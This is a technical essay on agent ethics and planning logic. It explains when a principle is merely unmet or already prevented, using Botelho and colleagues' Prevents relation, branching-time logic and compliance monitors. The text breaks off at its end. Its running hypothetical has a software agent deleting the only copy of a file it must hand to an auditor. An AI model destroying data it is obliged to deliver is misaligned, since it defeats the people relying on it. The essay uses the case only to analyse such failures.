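# Prevention in agent ethics: when an action makes a principle impossible to meet

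## Not yet and no longer: the distinction and the ideas it needs

Agent ethics is the study of what agents ought to do and how to judge what they did. An agent may be a person, an organisation or a program that chooses its own actions. A *principle* is a demand that the agent's behaviour should satisfy. It is *unmet* if it hasn't been satisfied but still could be, and *prevented* once nothing that can still happen would satisfy it. For example, if you have a duty to write to a friend and haven't yet, the duty is unmet while the friend is alive and prevented once the friend has died.

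In *Learning Rhetorical Structure Theory-based descriptions of observed behaviour*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2022) graded how far a behaviour satisfies a principle, with "prevented" as the lowest grade. They took the relation behind "prevented", in which one thing permanently rules out another, from William Mann and Sandra Thompson's theory of how the parts of a text relate to each other. They took the grading of satisfaction from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

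### One file, four Wednesdays

A software agent must hand a file to an auditor by Friday. The agent keeps the file on a disk, and nobody can recreate it from other records. On Wednesday, one of four things happens:

- (a) The agent has not sent the file, which is still on the disk.
- (b) The agent deletes the file, and there was no other copy.
- (c) The disk fails through nobody's act and takes the only copy with it.
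- (d) The agent deletes the file while a backup exists, from which it can restore the file before Friday.

An observer who asks only "has the auditor got the file?" gets the answer "no" in all four cases. The answer is correct but little help in deciding what to do on Wednesday afternoon. If the agent has just been slow, or has a backup, a reminder is worth sending. If the only copy is gone, a reminder is pointless and someone should warn the auditor. The answer also doesn't distinguish a file the agent deleted from one lost when the disk failed on its own.

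Working compliance software can miss the same distinction. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reads a record of events and gives each obligation one or more statuses: active, fulfilled, not satisfied, violated or expired. In one example, a doctor must sign a diagnostic report within 12 hours of a patient's discharge. If the record shows no signature, the obligation is "not satisfied" up to the deadline and "violated" after it. Under these definitions, all four cases of the auditor's file are "not satisfied" on Wednesday. The two in which the only copy is gone become "violated" on Saturday, three days after the last chance to prevent the violation.

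The problem is worse without the Friday deadline, because under these definitions an obligation with no deadline is never violated. An agent that had destroyed the only copy would stay "not satisfied" forever, the same status as an agent that was just a bit slow. In fairness, the monitor is designed to check a record against rules, not to forecast. Akaichi and colleagues also hold facts fixed for simplicity and let only events accumulate, so there is no obvious way to record, as a change of fact, that the file no longer exists.

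*A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) uses a wider test, under which an obligation is violated once the agent can no longer perform the required action, for example because a deadline has passed. Taken literally, this test would catch the deletion on Wednesday. But applying it before the deadline requires a description of what can still happen, which a list of past events does not contain.

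### States, actions and what they need

Botelho and colleagues describe the world at one moment as a *state*, which is a set of *propositions*, the statements true at that moment. The example of the auditor's file needs only three propositions: the disk holds the file, the backup holds it, and the auditor has it. An *action* leads from one state to the next. Its *preconditions* are the propositions that must be true before the agent can perform it, and its *effects* are the propositions it makes true or false. A *behaviour* is the whole sequence of states and the actions that link them.

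Sending the file has the precondition that the file is on the disk and the effect that the auditor has it. Deleting the file has the same precondition, but makes it false by removing the file from the disk. Restoring the file requires the backup and puts the file back on the disk.

| Wednesday | True afterwards | What still gets the file to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) not sent | the disk holds the file | send |
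| (b) only copy deleted | none of the three | nothing |
| (c) disk fails | none of the three | nothing |
| (d) deleted, backup exists | the backup holds the file | restore, then send |

A state is *reachable* if some sequence of available actions leads to it, and the right-hand column lists such sequences. In the middle column, deleting the only copy and losing the disk lead to exactly the same state, so nobody could tell the two apart on Wednesday evening from these propositions alone. The state shows that no way of delivering the file remains, but to find out who or what closed the last way, one has to go back through the behaviour. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, makes the same observation about business procedures, where two runs can pass through different states and end in the same one.

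In Botelho and colleagues' model, only the agent's own actions link one state to the next, so the model cannot represent a disk that fails by itself. Describing the disk failure also requires the *environment*, meaning everything that affects the outcome and that the agent does not choose, including other agents.

Whether an action can be undone does not settle whether it makes a principle impossible to meet. In automated planning, the branch of computer science that works out sequences of actions towards a goal, an action is reversible if later actions can undo its effects. Deleting the only copy of the file is therefore irreversible, and deleting it when there is a backup is reversible. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) notes that irreversible actions matter because they might lead to dead ends, states from which the goal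 is out of reach. But an irreversible action can also fulfil the principle, as sending the file does, even though the auditor cannot unread it. And a reversible action can make the principle impossible to meet. If restoring the backup took a week, the deletion would be reversible but the file would still miss the Friday deadline.

How much undoing costs therefore matters as much as whether it is possible. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, analyze this for actions with uncertain outcomes. In their example, a shopping agent can undo "add to cart" at a cost of 1, whether or not the item was added. If the agent places an order and the item ships, getting back to a full cart costs at least 12: 10 for the return, 1 for a new search and 1 for adding the item again. Because adding can fail and force another search, the worst-case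 cost has no upper limit, though the agent will eventually succeed under the standard assumption that an outcome that keeps getting a chance to occur eventually will.

The same thing can happen to the backup if cost is measured in hours. Suppose each attempt to restore the file might fail and the agent has to keep trying. That is enough for a duty to hand the file over some day, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can hand it over by Friday.

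### The future as a tree

Philosophers represent what can still happen by picturing time as a tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) traces this picture to a letter Saul Kripke wrote to the logician Arthur Prior in September 1958. Each point in the tree is a moment, and each complete path is a *history*, one full course of events. Histories share a past and then divide, but they never merge again, so each moment has one past and usually many futures.

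At a moment when the auditor does not have the file, the principle is unmet if at least one history through that moment goes on to a later moment at which the auditor has it (in time, if there is a deadline), and prevented if no history does. Since one such history is enough, calling the principle unmet does not predict that the auditor will get the file. If an agent simply has not sent the file yet, its possible futures include some in which the disk fails on Thursday and some in which the agent never gets round to sending it.

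Prior wanted philosophers to respond to the claim that something was possible by asking "When was it possible?" For the agent that deleted the only copy of the file, delivery was possible until the deletion on Wednesday. On Thursday it is still true that the file could have reached the auditor, because on Tuesday there were histories in which it did, but it is no longer true that it can. A *preventing action* is one that changes a principle's status from "can still be met" to "prevented".

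These possibilities do not depend on what anybody knows. If the agent has forgotten about its backup, the principle is unmet but can still be met, and an observer who believes the file is lost for good is wrong. This keeps the definition simple but makes it harder to use, since a real observer has only a model of the tree, which may lack a branch.

Determinism looks like a more serious worry. If only one future was ever possible, every principle that ends up unsatisfied was prevented from the beginning, so it was never true that the principle was just not satisfied yet. Prior believed that some events really are open, but the distinction can be drawn without that assumption. A tree can represent the possible developments of any system, and for a software agent its branches can stand for what each available action would lead to, even if physics determines which action the agent will take.

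### Three kinds of principle

What a principle demands determines when it becomes prevented. Governatori distinguishes *achievement* obligations, which require the bearer to bring something about at least once, from *maintenance* obligations, which require the bearer to keep something true throughout a period. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) considers expressing achievement as "eventually" and maintenance as "always" in temporal logic, the logic of statements about time. Obligations with deadlines differ enough to count as a third kind.

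**Reach a state at some time.** Suppose the auditor must get the file, but no date is set. The principle is unmet, but not yet impossible to meet, as long as the file can still be delivered. An agent can put the job off for years without changing this, because only an event such as the loss of the last copy makes delivery impossible. None of the principles that Botelho and colleagues consider has a deadline. Their category is most useful in this setting, because there is no date on which the failure would come to light anyway.

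**Reach it by a deadline.** *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) defines an obligation by a requirement, a trigger that brings it into force, and a deadline. An achievement obligation is satisfied if the requirement comes true at or after the trigger and the deadline has not come first. Passing time can prevent such a principle, just as an event can, and it can do so before the deadline. If a six-hour file transfer is due by midnight on Friday and has not started, the principle is prevented just after six in the evening, even though the file is still on the disk and nearly six hours remain.

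**Never enter a state.** Suppose we add a rule that no outsider may ever hold the file. This principle starts out satisfied, so there is normally no period of "not yet". One leak prevents it immediately and permanently. Getting the leaked copy back does not help, because the rule covers every state and one has already violated it. Governatori's maintenance obligations likewise count as violated if a single state in the period falls short. In one awkward case, the principle is prevented before anyone breaks it. If on Wednesday the agent schedules the file for automatic publication on Friday and nobody can cancel it, no outsider has the file yet. But every history from that moment contains the leak, so by the test of the tree the principle is already prevented on Wednesday.

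### Obligation, violation and responsibility

A principle need not bind anybody. Botelho and colleagues count the goals that an observer attributes to an actor as principles, and an actor who misses its own goal has not necessarily wronged anyone. An *obligation*, by contrast, has a bearer. Governatori uses a legal definition: a situation, act or course of action that legally binds the bearer, where failure to achieve or perform it results in a violation. He treats a prohibition as an obligation to do or bring about the opposite. Unlike other constraints on a process, obligations can be broken by the bearer without stopping the process.

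A *violation* is the breach itself, and it need not coincide with prevention. By Governatori's definition, an achievement obligation is violated if no state up to the end of its period satisfies it. The agent that deletes the only copy therefore prevents its duty on Wednesday and violates it when Friday ends. Between those times, the breach has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided. A violation can also leave something to be done. Under an Australian telecommunications code, a supplier must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days, and must still acknowledge it after missing that deadline. Likewise, an auditor may still want the file on Monday, when the duty to deliver it by Friday can no longer be met but the duty to deliver it at all is only unmet.

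*Causal responsibility* means having brought about or allowed an outcome by one's choice. *Moral responsibility* requires more, and is the relation to an action that makes it proper to hold someone to account for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame. A young child can also cause harm without yet having the capacities that moral responsibility requires. The agent that deleted the only copy is causally responsible for the prevention. If it had good reason to believe that the auditor's office held a duplicate, the case for blame is weaker, but the agent is still causally responsible. Botelho and colleagues do not discuss whether a program has the capacities that blame requires. They are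 interested in an action that prevents a principle because it puzzles an observer, who may then find a justification for it. Blaming the agent would require a separate argument.

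## How one proposition prevents another

An agent can no longer meet a principle once something already true rules out what the principle demands. Botelho and colleagues call this relation Prevents/2, where the 2 means that it connects two propositions. Prevents(P, Q) means that if P is true in some state of a behaviour, Q is not true in any later state of that behaviour. In one of their examples, once someone has smashed an egg, it will never be intact again.

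Under Incompatible/2, P and Q are incompatible if they cannot both be true in the same state. Botelho and colleagues describe prevention as a stronger kind of incompatibility, but by their own definitions neither relation implies the other. A toy block cannot be on block B and on block C at once, but a robot can move it back and forth repeatedly, so the two propositions are incompatible and neither prevents the other. Prevention can also occur without incompatibility. If a file erases itself one step after somebody opens it, "open" and "on the disk" are compatible because both are true when the file is opened, but "open" prevents "on the disk" because the file is permanently gone from the next step on.

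Prevention also has a direction, unlike incompatibility. Being 20 years old prevents a person from being 10 later, but being 10 does not prevent them from being 20 later. A proposition can prevent itself, which means that it is true in at most one state of any behaviour.

Botelho and colleagues use prevention to define what is bad for an actor. A proposition is *undesired* if it prevents something the actor wants, and an action is undesired if it makes an undesired proposition true. This definition is narrow. A network fault that delays the auditor's file by a day is not undesired in this sense, because the agent can still send the file afterwards.

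### Propositions and actions on either side

Each side of the prevention relation can be either a proposition or an action, so the relation has four versions. The observer learns the version with two propositions from recorded behaviour and derives the other three.

| Version | Meaning | How the observer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition P prevents proposition Q | Once P is true, Q is true in no later state | From recorded behaviour |
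| Proposition P prevents action B | Once P is true, the actor cannot perform B in any later state | P prevents at least one precondition of B |
| Action A prevents proposition Q | Once the actor performs A, Q is true in no later state | A makes something true that is incompatible with Q and prevents Q |
| Action A prevents action B | Once the actor performs A, it cannot perform B in any later state | A makes something true that is incompatible with B and prevents B |

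A proposition is incompatible with an action if it cannot be true together with one of the action's preconditions. The last two rows require incompatibility as well as prevention because an action's effects begin one step after it. If the agent acts in state 5, the effect is first true in state 6, and whatever it prevents is absent from state 7 onwards. Without incompatibility, Q could still be true in state 6, or the agent could still perform B then. *Temporal Planning with Mutual Exclusion Reasoning* (Smith and Weld, 1999) is an earlier example of mixing actions and propositions in this way. It uses exclusions between an action and a proposition to plan with actions of different lengths.

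As an example of the derivations, suppose the agent can permanently lock the auditor's file. Anyone can still read and copy a locked file, but nobody can delete or unlock it. The file has no backup.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | on the disk, unlocked | locked |
| Delete | on the disk, unlocked | erased |
| Send | on the disk | the auditor has the file |

Prevention is not transitive. Locking a file prevents deleting it, because deletion requires the file to be unlocked and nobody can undo the lock. Deleting the file prevents sending it, because sending requires the file to be on the disk and an erased file with no backup can't be restored. But locking the file doesn't prevent sending it, because sending only requires the file to be on the disk, and a locked file is.

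Locking the file prevents deletion, and deletion prevents delivery, but locking does not prevent delivery. Deletion blocks delivery only in behaviours where the agent deletes the file, and there are none after locking. If anything, the lock protects delivery. Prevention is also not symmetric in this example. Deleting the file prevents the agent from sending it, but sending it does not prevent deletion, because the agent can delete its own copy afterwards.

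The derivation needs the proposition "erased", even though an erased file is just one that is no longer on the disk. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2019) uses a model in which a state lists only what is true, and its axioms for preventing actions likewise consider only what an action makes true. An action that only removed the last copy would make no proposition true, so it would not count as preventing anything under the axioms. The paper's toy world of blocks avoids this problem because it includes the proposition "clear", which is true of a place with nothing on it. Anyone who applies the definitions elsewhere has to add such propositions by hand.

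### From "will not" to "cannot"

An observer who never sees Q follow P does not yet know why. Botelho and colleagues distinguish three sources of such a pattern:

- The nature of the world. An actor aged 20 will not be 10 later, whatever it wants and whatever it can do.
- The actor's capabilities. After smashing an egg, the actor has no action that makes it intact.
- The actor's goals. A robot that wants to build a stack with A on B and B on C never puts A on C once C is on B. It could, but this would not help it to build the stack.

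All three look the same in a record of behaviour, but a pattern that comes only from the actor's goals is a habit and does not make anything impossible. The learning algorithm therefore has two stages. It first collects every pair of propositions P and Q such that Q never follows P in the recorded behaviour. It then looks for a plan, using only the actor's own actions, that leads from a state where P is true to one where Q is true, and drops the pair if such a plan exists. "C on B" followed by "A on C" passes the first stage, but the second removes it because a single move puts A on C when both A and C are clear.

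Collecting recordings shows that Q did not follow P, and enough of them support a prediction that Q will not follow P. The planning check shows that Q cannot follow P, because it covers what the actor could have done as well as what it did.

To run this check, the observer must know which actions the actor can perform, which it learns from the same recordings. In the model from *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, an action's preconditions are whatever was true every time the actor performed it, and its effects are the differences between the states before and after. Some actions occur so rarely that irrelevant facts happen to be true every time. The observer therefore generalises from particular moves, such as moving A from position 1 to B, to a description of moving any block from any place to another. This also lets it plan with moves that never occur in the recordings, such as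 moving C from A to B.

Mistakes in this step affect which preventions the algorithm keeps. If the description of an action permits too much, the planner will find plans that the actor could not carry out, and the algorithm will discard real preventions. If the description permits too little, the algorithm will treat some habits as impossibilities.

"Cannot" also means only that this actor cannot. Suppose the agent has no way to restore an erased file but a technician does. Deleting the file then prevents sending it if we count only the agent's actions, but not if we also count the technician's. The algorithm does not label the pairs it keeps, so its output does not distinguish a limit of the world, such as age, from a limit of one actor. Running the planning check again with more actions could separate some of them, because any prevention that then disappeared must have come from the first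 actor's limits.

### The same relation in branching-time logic

Botelho and colleagues do not use branching-time logic, but their relation translates neatly into computation tree logic, a standard language for statements about a tree of possible futures:

AG(P → AX AG ¬Q)

Here A means "on every path from this point", G "at every state from now on", X "at the next state", the arrow "if … then …" and ¬ "not". The formula means that on every path, at every state, if P is true, then Q is false at every later state on every path from there.

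The X matters because G includes the present state. *Supplement to Temporal Logic* (Goranko and Rumberg, 2020) states that "φ is always true on every path" is equivalent to "φ is true now, and from the next state on it is always true on every path". Dropping AX gives AG(P → AG ¬Q), which also forbids Q in the state where P is true. This formula combines prevention with incompatibility, and the axioms for preventing actions require both. The self-erasing file satisfies the formula with AX but not the one without it.

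Whether the branching formula means "cannot" or only "will not" depends on which tree its A ranges over. Linear temporal logic describes a single run and has no A. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives a form equivalent to G(P → G ¬Q) for the requirement that Q be absent after P. The collecting stage tests this formula on each recorded run, with an X added to exclude the present state. The planning check extends the claim to a tree that contains every sequence of actions available to the actor, including those it would never choose. If the tree contained only the paths the actor would take, the same branching formula would mean only "will not".

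If P can never be true, the translated formula is true for any Q, so an impossible proposition oddly counts as preventing every proposition. Botelho and colleagues avoid this by considering only propositions that the observer has seen.

### Exclusion in automated planning

Planning programs have long used relations like these to skip any plan that contains an impossible combination. *Mutual exclusion*, or mutex, applies to two facts or two actions that cannot share a time step, so for facts it corresponds to incompatibility. *Long-Distance Mutual Exclusion for Propositional Planning* (Chen, Xing and Zhang, 2007) extended it to different time steps under the name *londex*.

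One method is to group facts that exclude each other, such as the possible locations of one piece of cargo, and draw a graph with an arrow from one fact to another if a single action can make that change. If the shortest route from fact f₁ to fact f₂ has r steps, no valid plan can have f₂ true at the same step as f₁ or fewer than r steps later. For example, cargo at location 1 must be loaded onto a truck and unloaded before it can be at location 2, so it cannot be there in fewer than two steps.

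A two-step delay is not prevention. Londex rules out f₂ permanently only if there is no route, so that the distance is infinite, and then it matches the formula without AX. Botelho and colleagues write that their relation captures londex, but this is true only for infinite distances.

A londex built from one graph can also miss a prevention. In the same example, the only truck has no route from location 3 to location 1, so cargo at location 3 can never get to location 1. But the cargo's own graph still shows a two-step route, loading and unloading, because the truck's movements belong to a different graph. *Long-distance mutual exclusion for planning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2009), the version that Botelho and colleagues cite, added a second level of londex that accounts for interactions between graphs.

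The planning check would catch the stranded cargo because it looks for a complete plan, but it can require a great deal of computation. As Chen and colleagues note, this kind of planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Londex constraints take only polynomial time to generate, so the work grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. The choice is therefore between a faster test that misses some preventions and a complete one that may not finish. If an observer stops searching early and treats "no plan found" as "no plan exists", it will report preventions that are not real.

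Even incomplete constraints can make a planner faster. On one truck-scheduling problem, Chen and colleagues generated 12,421,196 londex constraints where the original planner had 199,219 mutex constraints, and the planner ran 4.3 times faster. But these constraints contain no new information about the world, since they follow from the descriptions of the actions. Sideris and Dimopoulos (2010) proved in *Constraint Propagation in Propositional Planning* that a better encoding of the planning problem makes many londex constraints redundant, because the solver derives the same exclusions anyway. A learned Prevents relation differs because its observer starts with no description of the actions and has to work one out from behaviour.

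### What the test with blocks showed

Botelho and colleagues tested their definitions on a simulated robot with three blocks, A, B and C, and four positions on a table. The robot moved one block at a time until A was on B and B was on C. They recorded it starting from all 120 possible layouts: 24 with all three blocks on the table, 72 with two stacked and one apart, and 24 with all three in one stack.

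This world contains no preventions, because the robot can reverse every move and, with a spare position on the table, can get from any layout to any other. The researchers added artificial propositions to the recordings so that there would be preventions to find.

In one test, the researchers added either P or PreventingP to each state at random until PreventingP came up, then added neither to later states. The algorithm correctly concluded that PreventingP prevents both P and itself, since PreventingP never occurred twice in a behaviour. In another test, they kept PreventingP in every later state. The algorithm again found that it prevents P, and correctly did not find that it prevents itself. In the test for undesired propositions, they added one that prevents "A on B", which is part of the robot's goal. The observer learned this and derived that the added proposition was undesired.

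So the algorithm can find a planted pattern, and it can rule out the robot's habits as preventions, since it reported no natural ones. But the planted pairs barely tested the planning check. The researchers added P, and none of the robot's moves could produce it, so the planner had no action that could restore it. A harder test would use a robot that could glue blocks together. The robot could then put A on C from some states but never again from others, and the algorithm would have to distinguish them.

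The test with the goal is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that every recorded behaviour succeeds. If "A on B" is true in every final state, it comes after everything that was true earlier, so nothing earlier can count as preventing it. Only a proposition confined to final states could pass the collecting stage, and it would pass trivially, because nothing comes after it. Botelho and colleagues do not explain how they arranged the recordings for this test. From ordinary recordings of success, an observer could not learn what makes a goal permanently unreachable, because it would never see a goal become unreachable. This seriously limits the method's use on failures.

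Botelho and colleagues acknowledge two major drawbacks, the assumption of success and the need to observe every starting layout. Observing every layout quickly becomes impractical. Ten blocks on four positions, for example, can be arranged in just over a billion ways. If the observer saw only a sample, the collecting stage would let through more accidental patterns, and the result would depend more on the planner and on what the observer had learned about the actions.

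### Prevention by several things together

Prevents/2 also takes only one proposition on each side, a limit that more recordings would not fix. If the auditor's file has a backup, erasing only the disk copy or only the backup does not prevent delivery, but erasing both does.

Even with no backup, one proposition is not enough. "Erased" does not prevent "the auditor has the file", because the agent may have sent the file before erasing its own copy, in which case the auditor still has it afterwards. (The example with the lock used the action of sending for this reason.) What prevents the auditor from ever having the file is that it is erased *and* not yet delivered. Branching-time logic can express this easily, with ∧ for "and" and "delivered" for "the auditor has the file":

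AG((erased ∧ ¬delivered) → AX AG ¬delivered)

The same problem arises on the other side of the relation. Suppose the agent can open a file only if the file and its key are on the same disk, and damage to the disk leaves room for just one of them. The damage doesn't prevent either one alone from being on the disk, but it prevents both from being there together, so the agent can never open the file again. The axiom for actions would not capture this because it checks preconditions one at a time.

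Botelho and colleagues offer a possible partial remedy. Their observer can learn that one proposition is equivalent to several others together, as "stacked" is equivalent to A on B, B on C and nothing on A. A proposition "no copy left" could then be the first argument of Prevents/2. But the observer can learn such a definition only if its sensors already report the compound proposition, so somebody must have anticipated the combination.

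The alternative is to search through combinations, whose number grows quickly. The world of three blocks has 25 propositions that change from state to state, so the left side of the relation has 25 candidates. Seven of these propositions are true in any one state, so the 120 layouts allow up to about 15,000 combinations. *Computing higher order exclusion relations in propositional planning* presents an algorithm that finds all sets of propositions, of any size, that cannot be true together at a given time, but concludes that computing them all is impractical for most non-trivial problems.

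## Unmet or prevented: the status of a principle

An agent's status with respect to a principle depends on what the principle demands, what is true now and what was true earlier, so an observer cannot determine it just from knowing that one proposition prevents another. Botelho and colleagues define four kinds of principle and a short scale of statuses, and give sample logical rules, or *axioms*, for assigning a status in each state.

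### Four principles that depend on the actor's goals

- Desired(P): P is one of the actor's goals, so the behaviour should include a state in which P is true.
- Undesired(P): P would prevent something the actor wants, so the behaviour should include no state in which P is true.
- Mandatory(P): P is not a goal, but the actor cannot reach its goals unless P is true at some point.
- MustPrecede(P₁, P₂): P₁ should be true before P₂, unless both are true at the start.

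The status "desired" depends only on the actor's goals, while the other statuses also depend on what the actor can do. For example, the robot that stacks A on B on C can move only one block at a time, so it has to put B on C before it can leave A on B for good. In their earlier paper on software agents, Botelho and colleagues attribute such ordering requirements to the combination of the agent's environment, goals and capabilities. A new capability can therefore remove an ordering requirement. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) describes a world of blocks in which the agent can pick up a tower of two. A robot that could also set such a tower down on C could put A on B first.

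Mandatory and MustPrecede closely resemble concepts in automated planning. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) defines a *landmark* as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) uses *reasonable orderings*, which place fact L before fact L′ if L′ must be true when the agent first achieves L or afterwards, and achieving L′ too early would mean undoing it to get L. This fits the robot, because A has to come off B before B can move.

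If no plan reaches the goal, every fact is a landmark by definition, because no successful plan does without it. The same problem arises with "mandatory", read literally. Once the last copy of the auditor's file is gone, it is trivially true that the agent cannot deliver the file without first restoring the backup, but it is equally true that the agent cannot deliver it without first painting the office. Botelho and colleagues avoid this problem because every behaviour they record succeeds. Anyone who applies their principles to failures should stop asking what is mandatory for a goal once that goal is prevented.

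### From fulfilled to prevented

Botelho and colleagues rank four statuses from best to worst:

Fulfilled > Indifferent_state > Not_fulfilled > Prevented

- Fulfilled: the principle is satisfied in the state considered.
- Indifferent_state: the principle is not at stake in that state. This status exists only for MustPrecede, since the order of P₁ and P₂ usually doesn't matter while P₂ is false.
- Not_fulfilled: the principle is at stake and unmet.
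- Prevented: the principle is not satisfied and cannot be satisfied in any later state.

A fifth relation, Not_violated, covers everything except Prevented. A principle that is merely unmet therefore counts as not violated, and because these principles have no deadlines, it does so however long the agent delays. Botelho and colleagues regard a prevented principle as bound to be violated, so Not_violated stops applying at the moment of prevention, even if the behaviour is not over. If the agent deletes the only copy on Wednesday, its duty stops counting as not violated that day, rather than at the end of Friday.

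The name Not_fulfilled is misleading because the condition is stronger than ¬Fulfilled, the negation of Fulfilled. ¬Fulfilled is true whenever the principle is indifferent, unmet or prevented, while Not_fulfilled is true only if the principle is unmet. A rule that sends a reminder whenever a duty is ¬Fulfilled will therefore keep reminding an agent that has nothing left to send, but the same rule with Not_fulfilled will stop.

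One of the robot's recorded runs shows how the statuses change. It starts with A on C and B on the table.

| State | The robot's last move | Goal: A on B | Goal: B on C | B on C before A on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | unmet | unmet | indifferent |
| 1 | A onto B | fulfilled | unmet | unmet |
| 2 | A onto the table | unmet | unmet | indifferent |
| 3 | B onto C | unmet | fulfilled | indifferent |
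| 4 | A onto B | fulfilled | fulfilled | fulfilled |

In state 1 the robot reaches a goal and breaks the order in the same move. But nothing in this run is prevented, so every principle counts as not violated throughout, and by state 4 even the ordering principle is fulfilled. The axiom for MustPrecede requires only some earlier state in which B was on C and A was not yet on B. State 3 meets that requirement, so breaking the order in state 1 no longer matters.

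A stricter reading uses the constraint that Mantenoglou and colleagues call SometimeBefore, which here would require B to have been on C before *every* state in which A is on B. State 1 violates that constraint permanently. So "B on C before A on B" is unmet in state 1 if the robot can still meet it by doing the steps in the right order later, and prevented if every occurrence of A on B counts. The English phrase allows both readings, so whoever writes the principle has to choose one.

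### The axioms for a goal, applied to the auditor's file

In the axioms for Desired(P) below, P ∈ S means that P is true in state S, P ∉ S means that P is not true in S, and t ≤ S means that t is S or an earlier state. The original axioms also attach to each status the smallest set of facts that certifies it, but those sets are omitted here.

Desired(P) ∧ P ∈ S ⇒ Fulfilled(Desired(P), S)

A goal is fulfilled in any state in which it is true.

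Desired(P) ∧ P ∉ S ∧ ¬∃t, q (t ≤ S ∧ q ∈ t ∧ Prevents(q, P)) ⇒ Not_fulfilled(Desired(P), S)

A goal is unmet if it is false now and neither this state nor any earlier one contains a proposition q that prevents it.

Desired(P) ∧ P ∉ S ∧ q ∈ S ∧ Prevents(q, P) ⇒ Prevented(Desired(P), S)

A goal is prevented if it is false now and some proposition that is true now prevents it.

Let P be the goal "the auditor has the file", ignoring the Friday deadline. After variants (b) and (c), none of the example's three propositions is true, so nothing in the state can prevent P, and the axioms wrongly classify P as unmet. As with "erased" in the lock example, we have to add the proposition "lost" by hand. It is true when no copy exists anywhere, including with the auditor. Since nobody can recreate the file, "lost" prevents P.

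| Wednesday | Is "lost" true? | Status of the goal | Not violated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) not sent | no | unmet | yes |
| (b) only copy deleted | yes | prevented | no |
| (c) disk fails | yes | prevented | no |
| (d) deleted, backup exists | no | unmet | yes |

In these cases, the scale correctly shows whether delivery is still possible. It does not measure how much work is left, so the agent that must restore the file before sending it has the same status as the one that only has to send it.

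As the failure with three propositions shows, the axioms err toward calling a principle "unmet" when it can no longer be met. "Prevented" requires a known prevention, whereas "unmet" requires only that the observer know of none. Any prevention missing from the observer's list therefore causes this error, and gaps are likely because the list leaves out preventions that take several propositions together. A prevention wrongly on the list makes the observer give up on a principle that the agent could still meet.

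### When the preventing proposition does not last

The axioms for Not_fulfilled and Prevented don't cover every case. Not_fulfilled excludes prevention in the present state and in every earlier one, but Prevented requires a preventing proposition in the present state. If such a proposition becomes true and later stops being true, neither axiom applies afterwards.

Suppose the observer has no sensor for "lost" but has one for "the disk is wiping the last copy", which is true only while the wipe is running. In state 5 the file is intact and delivery is unmet. In state 6 the wipe is running and delivery is prevented. In state 7 the wipe is over and the goal has no status. It is not fulfilled, because it is false. It is not unmet, because a preventing proposition was true in state 6. The axiom for Prevented does not apply either, because no preventing proposition is true in state 7. Delivery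 is still impossible, but a program that treats every goal not marked "prevented" as open would start sending reminders again.

The same thing can happen without an unusual sensor. The file that erases itself one step after somebody opens it is an example, if the goal is to have it on the disk. While the file is open, it is still on the disk, so the goal is fulfilled. One step later, the file is neither open nor on the disk, and the goal goes from being fulfilled to having no status without ever being prevented.

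The repair is to let the axiom for Prevented cover the same stretch of time as the axiom for Not_fulfilled:

Desired(P) ∧ P ∉ S ∧ ∃t, q (t ≤ S ∧ q ∈ t ∧ Prevents(q, P)) ⇒ Prevented(Desired(P), S)

A goal now has exactly one status in every state. It is fulfilled if it is true. If it is false, it is prevented when a preventing proposition has been true in that state or an earlier one, and unmet otherwise. Prevention is also now permanent, as it should be, because if q prevents P and was true in state t, then P is false in every later state and t is in the past of each of them.

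The repaired axiom also agrees better with Botelho and colleagues' verbal definition of Prevented, which covers future states and does not require the cause to be still present. They offer their axioms as examples, so the gap is a mistake in one example and leaves the concept intact. Their results would not have revealed the gap, because the status changes they report come from the ordinary runs, which contain no preventions. The test in which PreventingP was true in a single state did create the situation that causes trouble, but they used it only to check whether the software learned the Prevents relation.

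The samples for MustPrecede have similar gaps. If P₁ and P₂ are both true at the start and stay true, the principle is fulfilled in the initial state and has no status in the next. This never happens with the robot's own ordering principle, because if A is on B and B is on C at the start, the robot's work is already done. The samples also lack an axiom for a prevented ordering. Suppose a clerk must approve the file before the agent sends it, and sending it permanently closes the approval procedure. If the agent sends it without approval, the principle is unmet in the next state under the axioms, because for MustPrecede they exclude only preventions from strictly earlier states. After that, the principle has no status.

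### Once, or at the end?

Suppose the auditor receives the file on Tuesday, reads it, and erases it on Thursday, after the agent has deleted every other copy. Under both the original and the repaired axioms, the goal is fulfilled on Tuesday and prevented on Thursday. This is correct if the auditor was supposed to have the file when the audit closed, but absurd if the auditor only needed to read it.

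Botelho and colleagues are not consistent about whether a goal must be true at some point or at the end. They describe Desired(P) as requiring that the behaviour include a state in which P is true, so once would be enough. But they also say that a behaviour aims at a state in which all the goals are true together, and that it ends there. Their example of a puzzling action fits only this second description. The robot takes A off B in state 2, and they treat that as a step away from the goal. If once were enough, the goal would already have been met in state 1, and removing the block would not have been a step away from it.

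Planning languages require the author of a problem to specify when a condition must hold. The language that Mantenoglou and colleagues use distinguishes a goal, which must be true in the final state; Sometime, which must be true in at least one state; and Always, which must be true in every state. Agent programming distinguishes achievement goals from maintenance goals. According to *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), an agent permanently drops an achievement goal once it has satisfied it, while a maintenance goal reappears whenever it is violated. The paper's example of a maintenance goal is a robot on Mars that has to keep its fuel above a certain level.

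Applied to the auditor, who has received the file and then lost it, these demands give different statuses:

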